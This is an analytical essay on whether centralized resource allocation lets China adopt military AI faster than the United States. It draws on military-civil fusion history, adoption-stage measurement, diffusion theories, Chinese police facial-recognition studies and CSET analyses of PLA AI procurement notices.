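# Does centralized resource allocation speed military AI adoption?

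## What is being compared, and how can speed be measured?

Centralized resource allocation means that one authority decides which projects get money, people, data and computing power. Many officials and analysts believe that states able to work this way, China above all, turn artificial intelligence (AI) research into working military capability faster than other states. They usually contrast China with the United States, a pluralistic system in which many agencies, firms, investors and legislators decide separately and any of them can start, refuse or block a project.

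In *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, US Air Force captain Alexander Farrow argues that China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors allows Beijing to turn investment in technology into military applications "rapidly and efficiently". *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, extends the claim from speed to scale. According to the paper, a technique that begins in a Chinese company enters military use through procurement, and further contracts and changes of doctrine then spread it through the force.

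Governments act on the claim because they expect the side that fields AI sooner to have the better military. The American edge may depend on how fast the country builds, adopts and fields new technology, according to GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a research summary from August 2026. Washington has tried both to slow China down and to speed itself up. In 2020 the Trump administration barred some Chinese students and researchers with links to China's military-civil fusion policy and restricted American investment in companies that support China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat. The Department of War (2026), until recently the Department of Defense, has since made speed an official measure of its own AI work. Some Western policymakers ask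 whether the United States also needs a top-down fusion policy, as Foreign Affairs' *Can China's Military Win the Tech War?* reports. Copying China's policy would be an expensive choice if centralized allocation speeds up only part of the process.

### Real countries mix the two systems

Neither definition fits a large country exactly. American defence is highly centralized in that the Pentagon is the dominant buyer of weapons, and a firm that builds a bomber has no other American customer for it. But Congress votes the money, the armed services run their own programmes, and a company may decline the work. Even the Department of War's January 2026 order on AI, issued by the secretary himself, has a heading that ranks competition above centralized planning.

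China's leaders set priorities centrally, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) also takes bids from many organisations. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, counted 3,789 organisations that bid for AI-related PLA work in public notices from 2023 and 2024, of which 1,560 won a contract. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (CNAS, 2021) found a patchwork of local industrial parks and policies rather than the single design that official rhetoric promises.

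Observers disagree about how far Chinese firms can refuse to share technology with the military. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share it under penalty of law. But the CNAS analysts wrote that the party-state needs no law to make a company hand over its technology, and that in practice it relies more on incentives than coercion. Liza Tobin, who directed China policy at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China (2024) that the difference between the US and China is consent, because American firms can opt out, while foreign companies' inventions are sometimes used in China without their agreement. These views are compatible if the Chinese state can compel firms to cooperate but usually prefers to offer incentives.

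"Centralized" can refer to at least two things: who sets the priorities, and who may compete to meet them. A government can control priorities tightly while opening up competition, which makes any Chinese gain in speed hard to attribute. The Foreign Policy Research Institute treats the spread of PLA suppliers as part of a system that Xi Jinping drives from the top. McFaul and colleagues, whose data the institute uses, say that the same spread could mean China has fostered some competition in an inefficient sector, and that it is unclear whether Beijing's policy caused the spread. If thousands of rival bidders make the PLA faster, a good part of the gain comes from competition.

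### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy at the centre of the argument, began in 1978 as civil-military integration. Deng Xiaoping introduced it to help the civilian economy and make the defence sector more efficient, and it encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. Under Xi Jinping the emphasis shifted towards using the civilian economy to strengthen the military, which specialists call "spin-on", as opposed to "spin-off", the use of military technology in civilian products. Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission for it with Xi as director, and the provinces created their own.

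McFaul and colleagues write that the military side of the policy has two aims. Closer ties between the sectors should let the PLA draw on civilian technology and resources, and easier access to defence contracts should expose the old suppliers to competition. Both aims respond to a weakness the CNAS analysts described, that slow state-owned enterprises had dominated Chinese arms production for decades and kept it closed off from the lively commercial economy. The consultant Greg Levesque (2019), in *Military-Civil Fusion*, described the policy as a gamble that challenges traditional ideas of central economic and defence planning. Outsiders thus often cite the policy as proof of the power of central control, though Chinese leaders adopted it partly to repair the effects of that control.

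Chinese officials have used the term much less in public since about 2019. It appeared in every annual government work report from 2014 until Premier Li Keqiang left it out in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post. Tobin credits American pressure: "We made it radioactive." Tai Ming Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023) reports that the authorities censored the phrase in 2019 and describes a broader successor, which aims to pool civilian, security and military resources under common national goals. Major Chinese media outlets and the defence ministry's website used the successor's name fewer than 20 times a year on average between 2017 and 2021, but 127 times in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi spoke about it to military delegates.

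McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the older term's decline unclear, though they see no change in Beijing's goals. The evidence for concealment is fairly strong. The Diplomat article lists provincial fusion commissions that still operate, a mention of fusion in the party's charter, and a 2021 Guangdong document whose appendix promised a fusion plan that the province never released. The national Five-Year Plan of March 2026 also omits the phrase, but K. Tristan Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, finds that it keeps the policy in substance, including "green channels" meant to speed advanced civilian technology into military use. Tang also notes that leaders keep repeating goals that earlier reforms failed to meet. The successor policy was still in its infancy when Cheung (2025) returned to it in *Back to the Future*. Beijing's loud promotion of fusion before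 2019 and its silence afterwards do not measure how fast the PLA adopts technology.

### The stages of adoption

Adoption happens in stages, and a country can be fast at one and slow at another. Researchers first show that a method works, and engineers build a prototype. The military then signs a contract for a product, and a unit later uses it in a real operation for the first time. The system spreads until ordinary units across the force use it routinely, a process called diffusion. Updates continue for as long as the system is in service. Fielding, a word that officials use loosely, means giving a working system to operational units, so a test or a display does not count.

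Outsiders can see the early stages of adoption better than the late ones, above all in China. Analysts at RAND (2026), an American research organisation, read more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA affiliations to assess the direction and difficulties of Chinese military AI. Such articles are good evidence of what Chinese officers and engineers want, but they don't reliably show what their units have. Prototypes appear at tests, trade fairs and parades. In September 2025 a formation of unmanned ground vehicles, including "robotic wolves", took part in a parade in Beijing. The parade showed that the machines existed, but not that a combat unit could maintain them, communicate with them or trust them under fire.

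Contract notices help to date a military purchase. A request for proposals is a published notice in which a military asks suppliers to offer a product or service, and an award notice records which supplier won. Neither proves that the goods arrived or worked, and the public Chinese notices leave out classified purchases.

A military AI system's first operational use usually becomes public through war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Jordan Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude model through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. This is far better evidence of use than any contract, but it doesn't show how many other commands work the same way.

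Routine use is the hardest stage to observe because it requires counting how many units have the system, how many people have trained on it, and how often they choose it over the old method. American budget documents, congressional hearings and auditors' reports supply some of this information, but the PLA publishes little that is comparable. Updates are also hard to track, and they matter more for AI than for most weapons because a model can fall behind its successors within months. The Department of War aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This target is public, but the department's figures on deployment speed go to the deputy secretary in monthly reports. The Foreign Policy Research Institute analysts recommend tracking how long it takes to first use a system in operations, update it, and withdraw a faulty version, as well as how often one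 part of the military copies a system from another.

Which country looks faster depends on the evidence used. Much of what outsiders know about China concerns papers, displays and contracts, while the American record also includes actual use and the problems that came with it. Comparing Chinese announcements with American fielding delays will make China look faster, while counting confirmed uses in combat will make the United States look faster.

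### Two invented countries

Suppose that Country A and Country B begin work on the same kind of system in the same month.

| Months from the start | Country A | Country B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 6 | 12 | A, by 6 months |
| First operational use | 24 | 30 | A, by 6 months |
| Half the force equipped | 96 | 60 | B, by 36 months |

An official in Country B who looks only at prototypes can truthfully warn that A is twice as fast. At first use, A's lead is still six months, but A looks only a quarter faster because it took 24 months and B took 30. But B equips half its force three years before A does.

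The comparison also depends on where measurement starts. Both countries take 18 months to go from prototype to first use, so neither is faster by that measure. From first use to adoption by half the force, A takes 72 months and B takes 30. Most of the difference between them is in diffusion, the stage outsiders see least.

The time taken to equip half the force can also mislead. If A has 1,000 units to equip and B has 200, A equips 500 units in 72 months, about seven a month, while B equips 100 in 30 months, a little over three a month. A's factories and training schools are more productive, but B's army changes first. Which figure matters depends on the purpose. A planner who fears a clash next year cares how many equipped units the rival can send, whereas someone studying institutions cares more about the share of the force that has changed its habits.

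The ranking can also reverse depending on the kind of system. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the United States ahead overall in its headline, but one Taiwan-based analyst thought China may have overtaken it in AI for drone swarms. Software that helps staff sort intelligence or choose options may also spread more easily than autonomous machines, which GovAI expects to be harder to adopt. Comparing one country's software with the other's drones would therefore not show which country adopts AI faster.

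### What can mislead a comparison

Even when an analyst compares the same stage and the same kind of system, the gap may have little to do with who allocates the money. A country at war, for example, tolerates more risk, cuts procedures and gets feedback from the front within days, whatever its system of allocation. It also has more chances to use what it has bought. The United States has fought repeatedly in recent decades, while China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Some of the public evidence of American use therefore reflects greater opportunity, and the PLA may have working systems that no outsider has seen in use.

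Money can speed adoption under either system, because a rich military can fund several rival designs at once and keep the first that works. Budgets are also hard to compare, because governments announce more than they spend. CNAS counted more than 35 Chinese investment funds for military-civil fusion, with planned funding of over $68.5 billion, which appears to be much larger than the budgets of comparable American bodies. But CNAS warned against comparing the figures directly, because there was some evidence that the funds did not spend everything they raised and that some claimed to have raised more than they had.

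A country that starts from behind can also improve quickly for a time, since others have already shown what works. Chinese defence organisations have borrowed openly from the United States. CNAS describes technology contests in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and an outreach team in Shenzhen that resembles the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Rapid progress while catching up is weak evidence of how a system will perform at the frontier. Slow adoption may also lead to centralization, which would make centralized systems look worse than they are. Xi, for example, seems to have made military-civil fusion a national strategy because earlier reforms had stalled.

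Secrecy hides both successes and failures. The Diplomat article describes Xi's 2013 speech to the party leadership about making China a maritime power. The official summary left out his call to speed up naval modernization, and foreigners learned of it only because staff at Xiamen University put the full text online by mistake. American records also have gaps. For example, the Department of War's AI order refers to classified annexes.

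Finally, analysts tend to study only systems that were fielded. Suppose one country starts ten projects, fields three after two years and cancels the rest. Another starts ten and fields eight after four years. The first country would appear twice as fast in a study of fielded systems alone, though it fielded fewer than half as many. Projects still under way cause a similar error, because the slowest ones have not finished and so are left out of the average. A fair test would follow every project that each country began in a given year, including those that were cancelled.

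## Why might central direction speed adoption, and why might it slow it?

A complete record of every project, including cancelled ones, would show which country had been faster, but not whether central direction was the reason. To judge that, an analyst also needs to know how central direction affects each stage between the first grant and routine use. Advocates and critics both have detailed accounts of these effects, and many of their claims can be true at the same time.

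### The case for speed

Central direction might speed adoption because one authority can fund the research, computing power, factory and training school together, whereas in a pluralistic system separate bodies approve each part on different schedules. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, an opinion piece on an Australian security website, describes the Chinese government as policymaker, supplier, customer and investor in AI. The United Arab Emirates works in a similar way. A state-funded institute there built Falcon, a language model that matched or beat models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures when it came out.

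Central authority can also keep officials from blocking a new technology. The US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from aircraft carriers and land on them by itself. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), attributes the decision to bureaucratic resistance. A leader able to overrule the admirals might have funded it. Lorna Enow's *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay from Oxford, goes much further, claiming without an example that China's government could decide on a Monday to add a new AI model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday.

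Access to data may matter more for AI than for other weapons. A model that recognises vehicles needs recordings from cameras and radars, and the units that hold those recordings have little reason to share them. A central authority can order every unit to pool them. It can also press companies to cooperate or make it easy for them to do so. The Strategist piece argues that Chinese and Emirati firms face looser enforcement of privacy and copyright rules than their Western rivals.

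Leaders who expect to stay in power can hold to one goal for longer. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and suppliers who believe the goal will last have a reason to build factories for it. A single authority can also set technical standards. If every drone in a force uses the same radio link and data format, engineers can install a new algorithm on all of them. Rival buyers often end up with equipment that cannot exchange data. Standards should help most late in adoption, when a system spreads from a few units to many. Pluralistic governments can set them too. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) describes a vetted list of drones and parts that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit drew up to make buying more efficient.

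### The case against

These powers help only if the people who hold them know what to order. News of failure reaches them through a chain of people, each of whom may have a reason to soften it. An engineer might find that a target-recognition system fails in fog after the officer above has reported success and a general has promised the system to the party leadership. If nobody passes on the result, the authority buys thousands more. AI adds to the danger because a failing model usually still gives an answer, so only users who can check whether the answer is right will notice. Enow gives the civilian example of China's COVID-tracking apps, which produced false positives that confined people who had no effective way to challenge them.

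If one authority chooses a poor system, the whole force shares the mistake, and a common standard spreads that system as easily as it would have spread a good one. With ten separate buyers, a few will probably choose a method that works, and the others can copy it.

The central authority may also own the arms makers, in which case it bears the losses when an outsider beats them. The slowness of state-owned arms makers was a main reason for China's military-civil fusion policy. Private incumbents in pluralistic systems also defend their position, but an outsider that one agency rejects can try another, or sell to civilians in the meantime.

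Vetoes also stop bad projects. The US Army's Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, was restructured several times before it was cancelled. According to Johansen and Kruck, a RAND evaluation found that its requirements were unrealistic. When a national leader has publicly backed a programme, stopping it amounts to criticising the leader, so officials may find it safer to keep funding it.

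The same concentration of power leads to corruption and promotion by loyalty. Suppliers who depend on one office have more to gain by bribing it, and an officer who owes his rank to a patron has little reason to tell him that his favourite project has failed. The party's purges of senior PLA officers may make the survivors even more cautious. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) lists corruption, misallocated talent and fear of expropriation among the reasons economists have usually expected autocracies to innovate less. For the last of these, it cites Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who by its account spent months in detention after angering the Communist Party.

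### Horowitz: cost and organisational change

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory helps to sort these arguments because it separates the problems that money can solve from the ones it can't. He set it out in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, and a review with the same title in Strategic Studies Quarterly goes through its main cases. In the theory, two things govern how far and how fast a military innovation spreads. One is financial intensity, roughly what the innovation costs to acquire, which depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian demand has already paid for the development. The other is organisational capital, an organisation's capacity to absorb change. An innovation requires a lot of this capacity when it changes how a force sees its purpose or lowers the standing of its elite, as uncrewed aircraft may do to fighter pilots.

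Nuclear weapons require little reorganisation, so their high cost was the main barrier to getting them. Suicide bombing is cheap but disrupts established ways of operating, which Horowitz argues is why older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. He also expects groups with many decision levels and veto points to have more trouble changing tactics, which supports the case for central direction.

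Aircraft carriers are hard to adopt on both counts, and their history doesn't fit any simple theory about political systems. Britain, a democracy, invented the carrier in 1918, but its navy was devoted to the battleship and saw aircraft mainly as spotters for the guns. The United States and imperial Japan, with very different governments, both turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China's navy, after twenty years of work, was only starting to become competent at it. The Soviet and Chinese governments could order ships, but launching and recovering aircraft and coordinating them with the rest of a fleet takes years of practice.

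Horowitz contrasts the X-47B with Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically. He argues that Maven was easier to adopt because it threatened nobody's status and left the services working much as before. If he is right, such software should spread fairly quickly whether or not resources are allocated centrally. Central direction concentrates money, so it should help most with expensive systems that require little organisational change. With cheap systems that disrupt careers, such as drone swarms that take over the work of crewed aircraft, it should help only if leaders overrule their own senior officers and then change recruitment, training and promotion to match. A pluralistic system has more people who can block such a change, but also more places where someone can try it first.

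Horowitz argues that nearly every kind of regime has a motive to adopt military AI, and he does not rank the two systems himself. Democracies want to spare their soldiers, and autocracies want to depend less on people they do not trust. His second variable is also hard to measure. He used age as a sign of rigidity in terrorist groups, but critics on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for international security scholars, replied that size would be a better one. The PLA and the US Army are both old and very large, so neither measure gives much reason to expect one to change more easily than the other.

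### Ding: spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which affect almost every activity. AI is probably one. Ding thinks a country gains less from inventing such a technology than from its diffusion capacity, the ability to spread the technology through the economy. He told the podcaster Kaiser Kuo in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025) that leadership depends on the channels between a country's Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities (he grew up in Iowa City).

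Ding's main warning is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970, which he revisits in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). By 1970 the country spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other, and American policymakers worried that it trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Yet one comparison of nine fields ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them across the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that the technology in everyday use in Soviet industry lagged behind American and West European levels in every major branch. Ding calls this combination of strong innovation and slow adoption a diffusion deficit.

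Ding finds a diffusion deficit in China too, meaning that the country is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. China ranked 83rd in the world on an international index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States. For 2020 and 2021, Ding also counted the universities able to train ordinary AI engineers, defined as those where at least one researcher had published a paper at a leading AI conference. China had 29 and the United States 159. This measure is crude, and the data are old for such a fast-moving field. Ding treats China's rapid spread of high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions. High-speed rail was well suited to central direction because other countries had already shown that it worked and the state was the buyer.

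Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, extend the argument to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to change a military broadly and slowly, partly by making the factories that supply it more productive. They also expect the gains to go mainly to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. Electricity is their test case. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia had a weak electrical industry and could not exploit the technology as fully as Britain did. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check whether Russia was simply slow to adopt any technology, Ding and Dafoe also compared the two countries' adoption of submarines, a narrower technology.

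Ding explains these differences by how well a country's institutions train many ordinary engineers to use a new technology. The evidence does not show that regime type is the cause. Japan, a democracy, led several industries in the 1980s but still spread computers less widely than the United States did. A government that concentrates on a few elite laboratories should therefore be early with prototypes but late with routine use. One that trains engineers widely should do better at routine use, whoever allocates the money. A pluralistic country with a strong civilian AI industry benefits militarily only if its armed forces can easily buy and hire from that industry.

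Ding's theory has gaps that matter here. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of his book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that the book leaves out the people who lose from new technology and how they respond, and that it cannot identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask, without answering, whether democracies and autocracies respond differently to technological opportunities. Ding's evidence is also mostly economic, and he told a congressional commission that his argument has less bearing on other kinds of influence, such as prestige (Ding, 2023). Soviet planners gave defence priority for resources, so a poor record in civilian industry may understate what they could do for their armed forces.

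### An American test of central control

Johansen and Kruck's article, published by Cambridge University Press in October 2025, tests competence–control theory. According to the theory, a government that relies on outside experts cannot maximise both their skill and its control over them, because tight control drives away or dulls the independent expertise it wants. Johansen and Kruck expect rapid technological change to push governments towards looser control, and strong geopolitical rivalry to push them towards tighter control. They find that these expectations fit how the US government controlled private experts in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, from the 1990s to the early 2020s. The article covers only one democracy and one field, and does not test a theory of regime type.

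| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | How the US mainly controlled innovators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | State and firms built capacity together |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Light rules and industry self-regulation |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | The state built capacity of its own |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Heavy use of firms under strict rules |

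The third period is the most relevant to central direction. The Pentagon sent most of its extra research money to its own agencies and in 2018 set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate AI across the department. The Navy planned a semi-autonomous combat drone, changed its requirements several times, and ended up with a drone that refuels crewed fighters. Johansen and Kruck report wide dissatisfaction with the results. Staff resisted change or lacked expertise, private companies offered better jobs to the people the government needed, and the government could not replace the firms' skills.

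This is evidence against the form of centralization in which the state does the work itself. The American case is of little use for judging China's mixture of central priorities and open bidding. The theory also predicts dissatisfaction with every form of control, and the lighter approach of the 2000s had its own failures, including Future Combat Systems. Johansen and Kruck explain the form of control and do not measure how long systems took to reach units. Their description of the late 2010s as a time of moderate technological change rests heavily on patent counts and is disputable, because the design behind today's language models dates from 2017. They expect the Chinese state to face the same trade-off but leave China to later research.

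### What Chinese police contracts did for AI firms

The best quantitative evidence that an authoritarian state can speed up AI comes from facial recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether firms produced more software after police contracts gave them access to government data. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one. They also collected the firms' software registrations, which China requires for new products and major upgrades, and trained a program to sort the products by intended customer.

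A firm that wins a police contract gains money, reputation and contacts as well as data. To isolate the data, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared police contracts with one another. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce if they had bought fewer. They then estimated this equation:

$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it}\,\mathrm{Data}_i + \sum_T \beta_{2T}\,T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

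$y_{it}$ is the number of commercial products that firm $i$ had released by half-year $t$, $T_{it}$ is the number of half-years between $t$ and the firm's first contract, and $\mathrm{Data}_i$ equals one if that contract was data-rich. The term $\alpha_t$ controls for anything that affected all firms at once, such as a national subsidy, $\gamma_i$ controls for lasting differences between firms, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_{1T}$, measures how much more output followed a data-rich contract than a data-scarce one. This is a triple-differences design because it compares output before and after a contract, across firms, and between data-rich and data-scarce contracts.

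Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a rise of 20.2% over the pre-contract level, and 2.9 more products for government, a rise of 51.9%. Stronger firms tended to win the data-rich contracts, which alone could have produced the gap. But the two groups showed no difference in output or trend beforehand, and controls for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the result. The study counts products, so it gives less evidence about their quality, and the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time.

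The later study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues added data on political unrest. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after protests. Firms that won contracts in those places produced about ten more products within two years, a rise of 48.6%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts lost out. They also found that police agencies which had bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, adapting the organisation to its tools in the way Horowitz considers hard.

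These results support the claim that access to state data helps firms innovate, but they don't show that central allocation does. The buyers in the first study were local agencies, and more firms bid for the data-rich contracts than for the others, so competition was part of the mechanism. The advantage also isn't necessarily confined to autocracies. David Yang, who co-wrote both studies, suggests in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* that Western governments could treat access to their data as public infrastructure, like roads, while protecting basic privacy.

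Policing also differs considerably from war. Police cameras record the same streets every day, and a program that follows faces through a city can also follow shoppers through a store. A military needs data on equipment that its enemy hides, and much of what the military learns has no commercial use. The contracts and the technology that the firms sold also all predate 2020, and neither study measured whether the PLA adopted anything faster.

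### Predictions that evidence can test

The arguments lead to different expectations, and some of them conflict:

1. If the removal of vetoes is what matters most, a centralized system should gain ground after first use, because leaders can order the whole force to adopt. If Ding is right, it should lose ground at that stage unless enough people have the skills to use the system.
2. If Horowitz is right, the lead of a centralized system should be largest for expensive equipment that leaves careers alone. It should shrink or vanish for cheap systems that threaten senior officers.
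3. If bad news does not reach the top, a centralized system should cancel fewer projects, and cancel them later, than a pluralistic one. Secrecy will make this hard for outsiders to check.
4. If data access drives progress, PLA suppliers with military data should improve faster than similar suppliers without it, as the police contractors did.

The most important prediction is that central direction speeds adoption when the target is known and slows it when someone must discover it. Suppose that three designs might solve a problem and only one of them works. A central authority that puts its whole budget into one design at a time needs a year to build and test each. Three rival buyers who split the same budget need two years, but they test all three designs at once. If everyone knows which design is right, the authority finishes in one year and the rivals in two. If nobody knows, the authority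 takes one, two or three years, which averages two, the same as the rivals. If officials also need an extra year to admit each failure, the authority takes one, three or five years, which averages three, while the rivals still need two.

The central authority takes longer in this example because it backs one design and is slow to drop it. If it funded all three designs at once, it would take two years, like the rivals. The prediction therefore describes how centralized systems usually behave, and a well-run one could avoid the delay.

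To test the prediction fairly, analysts need to define "known" in advance, or they will call every success a known target afterwards. They could count a target as known if another military had already used a comparable system in operations when the project began. By that rule, software that finds objects in drone video was a known target for any country that started after Project Maven was in use, but the best way to command a large swarm under jamming was not. In the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's comparison of American and Soviet weapons innovation, Soviet leaders typically directed responses to weapons that the Americans had developed first, which suggests that the distinction is older than AI. The prediction would fail if China repeatedly adopted for routine use kinds of military AI that no other force had fielded, or if the United States proved quicker than China at copying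 systems that already worked elsewhere.

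## How much civilian AI has reached the Chinese military?

Hundreds of Chinese civilian firms have sold AI-related goods and services to the PLA, mostly in small contracts. There is much less public evidence that military units use what they bought. Most of what outsiders know comes from the PLA's public purchasing notices. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has published two studies of these notices from 2023 and 2024, one on the contracts the PLA awarded and one on its requests for proposals.

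### How CSET found the contracts

For the study of awards, McFaul and colleagues collected announcements of winning bids and of planned PLA purchases from a single supplier without competition. They searched these for Chinese keywords, such as "neural network" and "swarm", to find notices that might concern AI. They then compared each project's title with a longer list of words, some suggesting AI and some suggesting something else, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini model judge the notice against a written definition. If the two results disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. This left 2,857 notices.

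The definition covers anything that may involve AI-enabled systems, hardware that may carry or support them, and the collection or labelling of data, but not medical projects. A drone, a server or a virtual-reality trainer can therefore count even if it contains no advanced AI.

Many Chinese defence companies bid through subsidiaries, so the researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent. This probably explains why they first found 1,747 winners but report 1,560. They then used websites and business registrations to sort the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions (mostly universities) and nontraditional vendors.

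A nontraditional vendor is any firm that does not report state ownership, so the category can include firms with close ties to the state. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, until iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021. The buyers were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

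### Who won, and how much

Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a contract value, for a total of $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. If it spent $250 billion a year, the disclosed AI contracts would equal about 0.1% of two years' spending. The PLA's spending on AI is certainly higher, since classified purchases are missing, but these contracts alone could not equip a large force.

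The 338 repeat winners account for $387.1 million of the total:

| Supplier type | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

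Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. They won three contracts each on average, while the state-owned enterprises won about ten. These shares are calculated from the study's figures, with the number of state-owned contracts estimated from their total and average value.

The other $148.4 million went to organisations that won only once, which the researchers did not sort by type. Nontraditional vendors' share of the disclosed money would be 19% if they had won none of it and 47% if they had won all of it. Either way, most of the disclosed money went to state-owned enterprises and research institutions. State-owned enterprises' laboratories won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more money than all 243 repeat-winning nontraditional vendors won together.

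These figures only partly support the claim by the policy analyst Charles Sun, in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), that private firms rather than the state's own defence industry "are doing most of the delivering". Private firms won the most contracts but not the most money, and an award notice does not show that a firm delivered anything.

McFaul and colleagues also compared how often each type of supplier won the contracts it bid for. State-owned enterprises won 63%, and the other two types won 61% each. They argue that this challenges the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition, at least for contracts like these. But each notice lists no more than three bidders, so many losing bids are missing. The comparison also excludes organisations that won fewer than two contracts, and 2,229 of the 3,789 bidders in the full dataset won none. If most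 of those 2,229 were small private firms, the success rate for private firms as a whole would be far lower than 61%.

The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. The study reports 16%, perhaps from dividing the increase by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 one. The comparison starts in May because some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing. Their total disclosed value rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so contracts probably became slightly smaller on average. Some of the growth could reflect the PLA publishing a larger share of its purchases.

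Private companies were already supplying the PLA with AI before 2023. In 2021 CSET published an analysis of 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, drawn from more than 66,000 purchasing records. About 1.9% of public PLA contracts awarded from April to November 2020 concerned AI or autonomy. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. CSET estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. The $535.5 million disclosed over 2023 and 2024 is far lower, but this does not mean that spending fell, because that total includes only public contracts and CSET's estimate covers the whole force.

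### What the PLA asked for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, used the same search method to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. The paper concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later work.

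Many of the requests are for decision-support systems, which gather and analyse information to help commanders choose actions or targets. One PLA buyer wanted software to predict how certain kinds of event would develop, and another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think such systems matter especially to the PLA because it distrusts the judgement of its own officers. The PLA's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks that promise may no longer hold.

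Other requests concern finding American ships and submarines, for example by using AI to recognise them in sonar data. Some are for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit. One buyer wanted a library of fake video and audio drawn from material in at least ten languages, and another wanted portable deepfake equipment for Tibet. Many requests concern guarding bases, and a single security project required more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Some of the work is routine, such as forecasting weather at sea or translating Ukrainian documents.

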